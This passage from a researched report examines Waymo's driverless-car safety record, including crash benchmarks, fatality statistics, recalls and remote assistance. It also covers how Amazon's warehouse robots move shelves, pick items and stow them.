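Waymo employees wrote or helped to write all these studies. The best outside check is *Rise of the machines*, by IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They read descriptions of automated vehicles' crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes, from all companies, might have been reported in that case.

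Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (60% to 75% allowing for error), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

The IIHS study isn't wholly independent. Waymo supplied the mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist for such comparisons. However, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to produce the IIHS result from an average human crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't rely on mileage, because it compares only the mix of crash types. Its results agree with Waymo's on junctions and single-vehicle crashes, but its method can't show whether crashes became rarer overall.

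The allowance for unreported human crashes accounts for only part of Waymo's advantage. Without it, the benchmark for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. In the airbag comparison, which includes no such allowance, Waymo's rate is 82% lower.

A more serious objection concerns the adjustment for where the cars drive, which has a large effect, above all in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS found a human rate of 1.27 for the whole urban area. Much of the gap arises because the IIHS area includes Oakland and quieter suburbs, and because its figure makes no allowance for unreported crashes. Even without the adjustment, Waymo's latest rate is 55% below the human rate across all the cities in the IIHS study, which was 1.49 injury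 crashes per million miles. This comparison is biased against Waymo, because its count includes any alleged injury, whether or not the police recorded it.

Statistical adjustment cannot show how safe the cars would be in conditions they have not driven in. Quartz (2026) reported the criticism that they drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. None of the five areas in the analysis gets much snow, and the results do not include freeways. The benchmarks also don't account for the time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. This omission may not favour Waymo, because driving late at night is riskier and 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones.

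Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, and new cars have better brakes and warning systems. The Swiss Re study accounted for this by repeating the comparison with human drivers in vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's advantage shrank only slightly, to 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims.

Empty cars also make the software look somewhat safer than it is in the injury figures, because a crash has fewer people to injure when nobody is in the car. In the IIHS crashes, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes of occupied Waymos. However, airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

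All these benchmarks include human drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is the right comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when Waymo's cars replace ordinary ones, but the comparison doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Nobody has measured how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate is unknown.

Waymo's results also don't carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless operations with human ride-hailing in San Francisco. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human drivers. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that then ran a competing service, crashed much more often, although it had driven only about three-quarters of a million miles. Both companies had permission to carry passengers without a driver.

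### How many miles it takes to say something about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles contain only a few. If a fleet has λ deaths per mile on average, the probability that it drives n miles without any is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn).

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this probability at 5%. Then λn = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3, so

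upper limit on the death rate ≈ 3 ÷ n.

A frequently used figure for American drivers is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles; *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.13 for 2018 and 1.11 for 2019. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 3,600 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need about 17 months to cover that distance.

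Waymo's total was only four million miles short of this at the end of June 2026, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, rode into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. Although other vehicles ran into the Waymos in both cases, the crashes still count because the human statistics also include drivers who were hit by someone else.

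Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately because it says it has too few miles for a meaningful test, but its count of serious crashes includes them. That count was about three in June 2026, so it is very unlikely that there had been more than three fatal crashes in the five areas by then, unless Waymo was still waiting for a police report on another.

The national rate of 1.09 is a poor benchmark for these cases because it counts people killed on all roads, including rural highways, while the Waymo figure counts cars involved in fatal crashes on city streets. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in its four urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. To show that it is safer than these drivers, a fleet would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. The 50 million Waymo miles in the IIHS study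 included no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence because average human drivers would have had about one over the same distance.

Over 271.3 million miles, average human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo was involved in two, its rate was about 0.7 per 100 million miles, a third of the human rate. With two events instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the upper limit is 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over this distance about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time.

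The record thus suggests fewer deaths but doesn't prove it by the usual standard. Two other pieces of evidence support this conclusion. Serious injuries and deaths combined fell by about 95%, and it would be odd if nearly all the remaining crashes were fatal. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the accuracy of Waymo's simulator.

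The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a faulty update could cause several similar crashes in a week. Updates can also make old miles less relevant to the cars now on the road. Waymo pools its miles from all software versions, as researchers usually do for safety technology, because each version alone has too few to support any conclusion.

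More driving will reduce the uncertainty fairly quickly. If Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes up to June and no more followed, the upper limit on their fatal crash rate would drop below the human rate at about 286 million miles, which Waymo would reach in roughly a month at its spring pace. Showing that their rate is less than half the human rate would take about 570 million miles with still only two fatal crashes.

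## Where do driverless cars still fail, and how much do people help them?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they sometimes make mistakes that a careful driver would avoid. In 2025 and 2026 they drove past stopped school buses, blocked San Francisco junctions during a power cut and entered freeway lanes closed for construction. Hardly any of these mistakes caused a collision, so they barely affect the crash rates, but they show which situations the software still handles badly and how much the service depends on people. Remote staff respond to help requests from the cars, and other workers go out to free stuck cars.

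### Stopped school buses

In the United States, traffic must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed correctly, then drove on while the bus was still signalling.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file with the US road safety agency. Its software was already designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users will do. Because of that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved out of the way. The sensors had detected the bus, but the software gave clearing the bus's path priority over waiting.

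Waymo found the cause in October and updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying still. In December it recalled 3,067 cars, but they didn't need to go to a workshop because Waymo had already updated their software remotely.

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more of these violations in Austin after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) put the Austin school district's total at 23 by late January. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo had refused.

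One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, the software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

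Waymo's chief safety officer has contrasted the company's record around Austin's school buses with the more than 10,000 violations a year that human drivers used to commit there. But people drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo does, so comparing totals can't show who drives more carefully.

On 9 November 2026 the US road safety agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix for Waymo's school bus violations had worked, because most of the known violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That suggests improvement, although schools were closed for part of the period.

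### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a junction whose lights are out as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, the car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

According to Waymo, this arrangement worked for about the first five hours. Around 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and cars stood waiting in the road. Waymo shut down the service. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reported that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that stalled cars held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes.

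Waymo responded by giving its software information about power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. Each car had been treating its own junction as an isolated fault, whereas a human driver who meets one dark light after another realises that the power is out. The cars' caution made sense at a single broken light, but it blocked the streets when hundreds failed together.

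### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and has since had to stop them twice. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

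According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software in the May incidents may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that his car passed construction signs and flashing lights, sped up and drove through the zone with police in pursuit.

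Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 of them. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Its driverless cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of public rides on 29 July.

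The new software did not solve the problem. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame (Popa, *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones*, 2026). The next day, another briefly drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 to try to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then tightened its operating limits so that its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into areas marked off with cones (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026).

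California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo may still test there with a trained person at the wheel. It must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the department will consider lifting the ban. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only places outside California where it offered them.

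On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers, 30 November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on a fix for how its cars handle closed freeway lanes, and until then its only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

The other recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May in which a Waymo stopped when an officer told it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. Because the junction looked clear, the car moved off, and it collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. MIT's Talos had made a similar mistake at a junction nearly twenty years earlier. Waymo finished sending out a fix for the hand-signal problem on 6 November.

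The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries, and they are few compared with the hundreds of thousands of rides Waymo gives each week. It counts against the company, though, that cars entered closed lanes again after each of its corrections, in the spring, in June and on 6 November. Drivers meet lane closures regularly, but the closures are still part of the long tail because construction crews arrange cones, signs and barriers differently at every site. A car that recognises last month's closures may not recognise the next one.

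### Floods and other limits

Flooded roads are another problem for driverless cars. On faster roads, a Waymo that detected a flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April as a temporary remedy, but in May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. It has also removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service areas.

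When Waymo finds a weakness, it often restricts how its cars operate before improving the software. This protects passengers but makes the service less useful. Without freeways, a trip across Los Angeles takes longer, and the cars can't take passengers to towns outside the mapped area. A person with a driving licence can drive on freeways and reach those towns, usually even on roads they have never seen.

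### How a car gets help

When a driverless car's software can't proceed, or is uncertain how to, it sends a question over the mobile network to a remote worker. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras, along with other sensor data, and might confirm that a lane is closed, answer a yes-or-no question, or suggest where the car should go. The software checks the answer against its own sensor data and can reject it. It controls the steering, brakes and accelerator throughout.

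Waymo's remote staff do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time. The fleet then had some 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each person on duty. Half of the staff work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

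The staffing figures limit how much help the cars can be getting. Even if all 70 people were busy all the time, they could give each car an average of only

60 minutes × 70 ÷ 3,000 = 1.4 minutes of attention per hour.

If half the cars were parked or charging, remote staff could give each of the others at most 2.8 minutes of attention per hour. A taxi driver watches the road for the whole hour, so remote staff can't be doing most of the driving.

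The same arithmetic shows how a power cut can overwhelm the staff who help the cars. Suppose that during a power cut 1,000 cars each need an answer after every five minutes of driving, and each answer takes a person 30 seconds. Seventy people can give 140 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 7.1 minutes on average and spends about two of those minutes waiting. If cars in other cities keep half the staff busy, the average wait rises to more than nine minutes. On an ordinary day, when each car might ask once an hour, the same 70 people would have plenty of spare time.

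Waymo's median one-way delay for a message is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. These figures exclude the time a person needs to understand the scene. A car going 70 miles an hour travels about 16 metres while a message goes to the Philippines and back, and would travel another 156 if the person took five seconds to think. A car on a city street can usually wait for the answer, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, suggested in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that this lack of time is part of Waymo's difficulty on freeways.

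### Help on the spot

Some problems need a person at the car. Waymo has a specially trained team in the United States that deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and then directed the car to the kerb.

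Remote help can be too slow in an emergency. When a Waymo was in the way at the scene of a shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove it clear, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

An open door can strand a driverless car. In early 2026 Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash tried paying couriers in Atlanta to close doors that passengers had left open. One courier was offered $6.25 to go to the car and another $5 to shut the door. Motorised doors would eliminate this job, but cars that get stuck in traffic or lose power will still need someone to fetch them. The 70 remote workers are therefore only part of the labour behind a driverless service.

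### Systems that a driver supervises

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver must supervise it constantly. The driver has to catch any error the software misses, perhaps with only a second or two to react. A Waymo passenger can fall asleep, so the software has to detect when it needs help. A supervised system can therefore drive for hours without a mistake and still be far from ready to work unsupervised.

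Tesla's taxi service, which is separate from the system it sells to owners, gives remote staff more control than Waymo does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo says that its staff never steer or drive, although its American response team can move a stopped car. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide also let remote staff take control, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

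### Does a car that asks for help drive itself?

A car that gets advice from remote staff can still count as driverless by the usual engineering standard, as long as it could stop safely without that advice. SAE International, which sets standards for the car industry, defines Level 4 automation as a system that does all the driving within set limits and can bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. Changing Lanes compares remote staff to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft but don't fly them.

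Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, disagrees. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that these workers are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they don't operate the car fully from afar. The school bus incident of 12 January supports his view. The car had already stopped, and wrong advice from a worker in Michigan made it break the law. All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's software followed it in this case.

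Koopman's view may well be the better one for a court assigning blame, because a person can make the decision that matters. But the staffing figures are better evidence of what AI can do. One person can't drive 43 cars, so the software must be handling nearly all ordinary driving alone. It is less independent in unusual conditions, as the power cut showed. Extra remote staff also can't help when the software fails to recognise a problem, such as a construction zone, because it won't request assistance.

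Markey's office asked the seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to say. Outsiders could judge how independent the cars are much better if they knew how many requests for help the cars send per thousand miles, and how often the staff's answers change what a car does.

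## Which warehouse jobs can robots do, and how?

Warehouse work is mostly moving goods around the building and handling single items. Robots have moved goods on a large scale for more than a decade, because warehouse owners could rearrange the building to suit a simple machine. Taking an item out of a crowded shelf or fitting one in is much harder, and people still do most of this work. The most detailed evidence comes from Amazon, which runs more robots than any other company and has published results for two of its newest.

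### Bringing the shelves to people

In older warehouses, workers called pickers walk to the shelves to collect each order. Mohammed Khan, now a senior manager at an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, used to walk about ten miles a day as a picker, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company, made low, flat robots that drove under a movable shelf, lifted it and carried it to a picker who stayed in one place. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million, according to Dr. Web's *Amazon Robotics*.

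A robot of this kind needs very little intelligence. It tracks its position by reading markers laid out in a grid on the floor. It only lifts the shelf, so it doesn't have to recognise a book or a bottle of shampoo. It doesn't have to steer around people either, because they stay out of the area where it drives.

Other companies soon built similar systems. *Order allocation, rack allocation and rack sequencing for pickers* (2019) reported more than 30 suppliers and named Alibaba in China as another user. Amazon then had over 100,000 of the robots in 26 of its roughly 175 warehouses. Some robots can now also climb racks to fetch boxes, according to *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025).

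### How thousands of robots share a floor

Central software gives each robot its task and has to keep the robots from blocking one another. Suppose robots move one square per second. Robot A is driving along row 3 from column 1 to column 5, while robot B is driving up column 3 from row 1 to row 5. Each trip should take four seconds, but both robots would reach the same square after two.

| Second | Robot A (column, row) | Robot B without waiting | Robot B with one wait |
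|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 3, 1 |
| 2 | **3, 3** | **3, 3** | 3, 2 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |
| 4 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | arrived | arrived | 3, 5 |

One common method plans the robots' routes one at a time, in order of priority. The software plans A's route first and reserves each square for the second in which A will occupy it. When it plans B's route, square (3, 3) is already reserved at second 2, so it makes B wait one second. B could drive round through column 4 instead, but that would add two squares and several turns. If A were going to stop on the square for ten seconds, the detour would be better.

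The robots now need nine seconds of travel between them instead of eight, so congestion accounts for

(9 − 8) ÷ 9 = 11%

of their travel time. On a real floor, B's wait may hold up a third robot behind it, and that one may hold up a fourth. The software can't check every combination of moves either. If each robot had only five options at each step, two robots would have 25 combinations, but a thousand would have 5¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 699 digits. Planning one robot at a time avoids this explosion, but the resulting routes are not always the best ones.

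Amazon developed DeepFleet to predict the congestion. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon's robotics division, describes four designs of neural network trained on records of robots' movements. The most accurate one overall works much like Waymo's research model for traffic. It predicts a robot's next move from its recent moves and its nearest neighbours, and repeats the process to project the whole floor forward. Amazon trained it on about five million robot-hours and tested it on seven floors, using a week of records left out of the training. Over 60 seconds, its predicted paths were about 9 metres from the real ones on average, and its estimate of the share of time lost to congestion was off by 3.4%.

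Amazon announced in mid-2025 that DeepFleet would improve its robots' travel time by 10%. The DeepFleet paper tests predictions, not travel times, so the only support for the 10% figure is Amazon's own claim. A 10% improvement in travel time also wouldn't mean 10% more orders, because robots spend part of their time standing at stations while people work.

In the same announcement, Amazon reported that it had deployed its millionth robot at a site in Japan. BTW Media notes that the total includes machines with very different jobs, from shelf carriers on a fixed grid to arms that sort parcels. It may also include robots that Amazon has since retired, because the company has described them as "developed, produced and deployed", in the words of FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. Most of the robots only move things, and less than 1% are arms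 that grasp items or parcels. Scott Dresser, vice president of Amazon Robotics, said in October 2026 that the company had deployed only a few thousand such arms, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

### Why single items are harder

Amazon stores its goods in fabric shelves about 2.5 metres tall, divided into small compartments called bins. Unrelated products lie side by side in a bin, and elastic bands across the front keep them from falling out when a robot carries the shelf. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) report in *Stow* that workers put items into these bins more than 14 billion times a year, or about 440 times a second.

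This work is hard for robots, partly because of the variety of items. One warehouse can hold more than a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time, so engineers can't program a grip for each. Items and bands also block the robot's view of other items. A shirt in a plastic bag changes shape when something touches it, and a half-hidden packet may jam against the items next to it. There is rarely enough room to insert an item without pushing others aside, but older industrial robots were built to avoid contact. Aaron Parness, who leads Amazon's work on the problem, said in an article by Amazon that when these older robots hit something unexpectedly they "either emergency stop or smash through that contact".

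Amazon held a public competition on this kind of work every year from 2015 to 2017. In the first contest, robots had to pick items from a warehouse shelf, a simplified version of filling an order. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the 26 teams about their designs. In 2016 the robots had 15 minutes to move 12 items from a shelf to a box, and another 15 to move 12 items from a box to a shelf. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) explains that the organisers drew the items from a set of 39 and deducted points for dropping, damaging or misplacing them.

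In the final year's picking task, each robot had to put ten of 32 items into three cardboard boxes. The teams knew half of the items well in advance but saw the other half only 45 minutes before their run, which tested whether the software could handle unfamiliar things. *Vulcan Pick* reports that the winning robot succeeded in 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt. At that pace it would have picked about 86 items an hour. The challenges involved tens of products rather than millions, and the robots didn't have to run all day.

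### Learning which grasps will hold

Most warehouse arms hold things by suction. A pump removes air from a rubber cup, and the higher pressure outside pushes the item against it:

holding force = pressure difference × area of the cup.

A suction cup four centimetres across with a pressure difference of half an atmosphere can hold about 63 newtons, enough in principle for a six-kilogram parcel. If the cup lands on a wrinkle or an edge, air leaks in and most of that force disappears, so the robot has to choose a good spot.

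Amazon's Robin arm has to choose a grasp whenever it lifts a parcel from an untidy pile. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learned to do this from more than 394,000 real picks, rather than following a fixed rule such as taking the largest parcel first because a large surface is easier to hold. For each possible grasp, the system estimates the probability p that the parcel will stay attached. Such predictors usually learn from the same kind of loss as image classifiers, which is −ln(p) if the grasp held and −ln(1 − p) if it failed. The robot then considers the grasps from most to least likely to hold and rejects any that would cause a collision.

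Every pick gives the robot a training example, because it either holds or fails. Driving lacks such clear feedback. Even so, the learned method was only modestly better than the older one. Huxiu reports a success rate of 93.73% for the learned method and 92.28% for the older one, which means failures fell by almost a fifth.

Robots can pick parcels from a pile more easily than goods from a shelf. With a pile, the robot lifts from above, gravity holds the other parcels down, and often any parcel will do. A robot that fills orders from a shelf has to find a particular item and pull it out sideways without dragging out the items next to it.

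### Vulcan Stow: fitting items into full shelves

In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a pair of robots for its fabric shelves. One stows items and the other picks them. Both have sensors that measure how hard their tools are pushing, and in which direction.

Before the robot stows anything, a person takes new items out of their boxes, checks them for damage, removes any that are unsuitable, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. Each robot keeps up to 32 items waiting so that it can choose one that fits the gaps it finds. When a shelf arrives, cameras photograph it, and neural networks outline the items in every bin and estimate their distance from the camera. Hudson and colleagues trained these networks partly on artificial images so that they would learn to recognize items behind the elastic bands.

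The software then estimates how much room the robot could make. If the robot has to push things aside, a simple estimate is the width of the bin minus the total width of its items. On average this was 3.6 centimetres too low, because soft goods can be squeezed. Once the robot has worked in a bin, the software can also use how far the contents moved under pressure. The average error then drops almost to zero, although individual estimates still vary by several centimetres.

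Once the software has matched an item to a bin, a second arm hooks the bands out of the way. The main arm holds the item between two paddles with small conveyor belts built into them. If there is no gap, it slides a thin metal plank into the bin and pushes the contents sideways. A simple rule for this kind of force control is

speed of the plank = k × (target force − measured force),

where k is a constant. The plank moves quickly while nothing resists, slows as the items press together and stops when they push back with the target force. Its final position shows how much room there is. If there is too little, the robot keeps hold of the item and returns it to the queue. Otherwise the belts in the paddles feed the item into the gap.

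Hudson and colleagues had people check the outcome of 100,000 attempts by a robot to stow items in a working warehouse. The robot stowed the item correctly in 85.9% of them. In another 9.3% it failed but kept hold of the item. Something fell on the floor in 3.8%, and the robot damaged goods in 0.24%. The results depended heavily on whether the robot had to make room for the item first.

| | Used an existing gap | Pushed items aside |
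|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 79,800 | about 20,200 |
| Item stowed correctly | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item returned unharmed | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Item dropped, damaged or badly placed | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| Average time when successful | 10.9 seconds | 13.7 seconds |

Including time spent on failures, the robot took about 12 seconds for each item it put into an existing gap and 23 seconds for each one it had to make room for.

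In March 2025, the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, 8% fewer than the 243 stowed by people on the same floor. People were faster with their hands, but they lost time handling large items, crouching and climbing stepladders. One person can supply three robots, which together would stow about 670 items an hour, almost three times as many as one person stows by hand. That figure leaves out the people who clear up and repair the machines. At this speed and its error rates, each robot would drop about ten items an hour and damage one every hour and a half.

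Those results came from software that simply preferred the methods that had worked most often. A newer version predicts the chance of success for each combination of item, bin and method, and compares them by

expected rate = p × (N + 1) ÷ (T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N ÷ (T + t₀),

where p is the probability of success, N is the number of items stowed so far, T is the time that took, and t₁ and t₀ are the times a success and a failure would take. Suppose that the robot has stowed 40 items in ten minutes, a rate of 240 an hour. With the average figures from the table, using an existing gap would raise the expected rate to 241, while pushing items aside would lower it to 238. The robot should take that risk only if this particular bin looks better than average or if the alternative is to send the shelf away. In a separate test at one station, the newer version raised the rate from 308 to 326 items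 an hour.

The failures had many causes. In almost 5% of stows the second arm did not clear the bands completely, and a band could then fling the item back out. Thin or soft items gave the force sensors little to measure, so the robot sometimes let go of a toy that was only half inside. Books were a special problem because their pages caught on neighbouring items and folded back. As in driving, there is a long tail of errors, but most of these have minor consequences, so Amazon can put the robot to work and learn from them.

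### Vulcan Pick: finding one item among many

The picking robot gets only requests that suit it. Amazon already photographs its shelves regularly to track stock, and software uses these photos to assess whether the robot could identify, reach and hold the requested item. Requests that fail this check go to people.

When a suitable shelf arrives, one arm lifts the elastic bands and another photographs the bin. A neural network converts the image of each visible item into a list of numbers. It was trained to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same product, so the software can identify a product that was not in its training data by comparing its list with those from reference photographs. The software then generates about a thousand possible grasps on the item's flat surfaces, discards those that would cause collisions and ranks the others. The suction cup pulls the item forward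 onto a conveyor just below the bin.

The robot checks the view from a camera on its arm ten times a second. If the suction cup loses its grip, the software finds the item's new position and tries again, up to three times. If a neighbouring item starts to slide out as well, the robot pushes it back. These corrections raised the success rate from 86% to 91% in the trial that Park and colleagues describe.

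That 91% counts only the picks the robot attempted. From January to March 2025 the warehouse sent it 6,561 requests that had already passed the check. The robot rejected 19.4% of them on closer inspection, mostly because it found no safe grasp or because other goods blocked the item. It attempted 5,157 picks and completed 4,690, so it filled 71% of the requests it received. A person had to fill each of the others, and the whole shelf often had to make a second trip.

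In about two-thirds of the failed attempts, the robot did not get the item out, often because only a narrow side faced the front. In another quarter, it pulled out more than one item. It seldom took the wrong product, although it could confuse black earbuds with white ones in the same packaging. Damage was rare, with seven cases in the 5,157 attempts. Park and colleagues don't compare the robot's speed with that of people. The robot handled a little over 12,000 requests in six months, running about six hours each weekday. That is roughly 15 an hour, but the period included repairs and software changes.

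Amazon said in its publicity that the two robots could handle about 75% of the types of items it stores, at speeds comparable to people's. The stowing results roughly support the claim about speed. The 75% figure is less useful, because whether a robot can pick a box of tea depends on what is lying in front of the box.

### From a pilot to wider use

The stowing pilot used six robots in Spokane, Washington, and Amazon planned to add 30 there, according to Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*. Amazon assigned the robots mainly to the highest and lowest shelves, which are awkward for people to reach. Hudson and colleagues estimated that leaving the top rows to robots would make human stowers 4.5% faster.

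Expansion has been slower than Amazon first planned. Hogg (2025) reported that in May 2025 Amazon expected further installations in 2026. By October 2026 it planned wider use only in 2027, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026), though it still expected to more than double its total number of robot arms during 2026.

Research on the hardest step has continued. In *Learning 3D Affordances for Blade Insertion in Cluttered Stowing*, Li, Sawhney and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 10,000 real attempts to find places where the plank would fit. In 89% of test scenes, at least one of its five best suggestions was physically possible, compared with 71% for the best rival method. The researchers tested it on recorded scenes, so these figures don't show how many more items a robot would stow. They also mention "millions" of robotic stows a year, but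 even ten million would be less than a thousandth of what people do by hand.

In December 2026 Amazon announced FAR-1, a large general model for robots. Infobae's *Amazon presentó FAR-1, una IA para robots* (2026) notes that the model already runs on about 500 of Amazon's machines, but that the company did not specify their tasks.

Amazon used another robot, Blue Jay, much more briefly. It had several arms and combined jobs that had previously needed separate stations. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented it on Amazon's website in October 2025, but according to a note added to the page in February 2026, Amazon no longer uses it. Amazon had developed it in about a year, compared with more than three for earlier arms, and said that, like Vulcan, it could handle about 75% of item types. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* reported that it was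 expensive, hard to manufacture and difficult to fit into warehouse work, and that Amazon was also moving away from the type of building it was meant for. Faster development evidently didn't solve the problems of cost and installation. TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project* reported that Amazon later called Blue Jay a prototype and moved the staff working on it to other projects that use the same technology.

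### Warehouses outside Amazon

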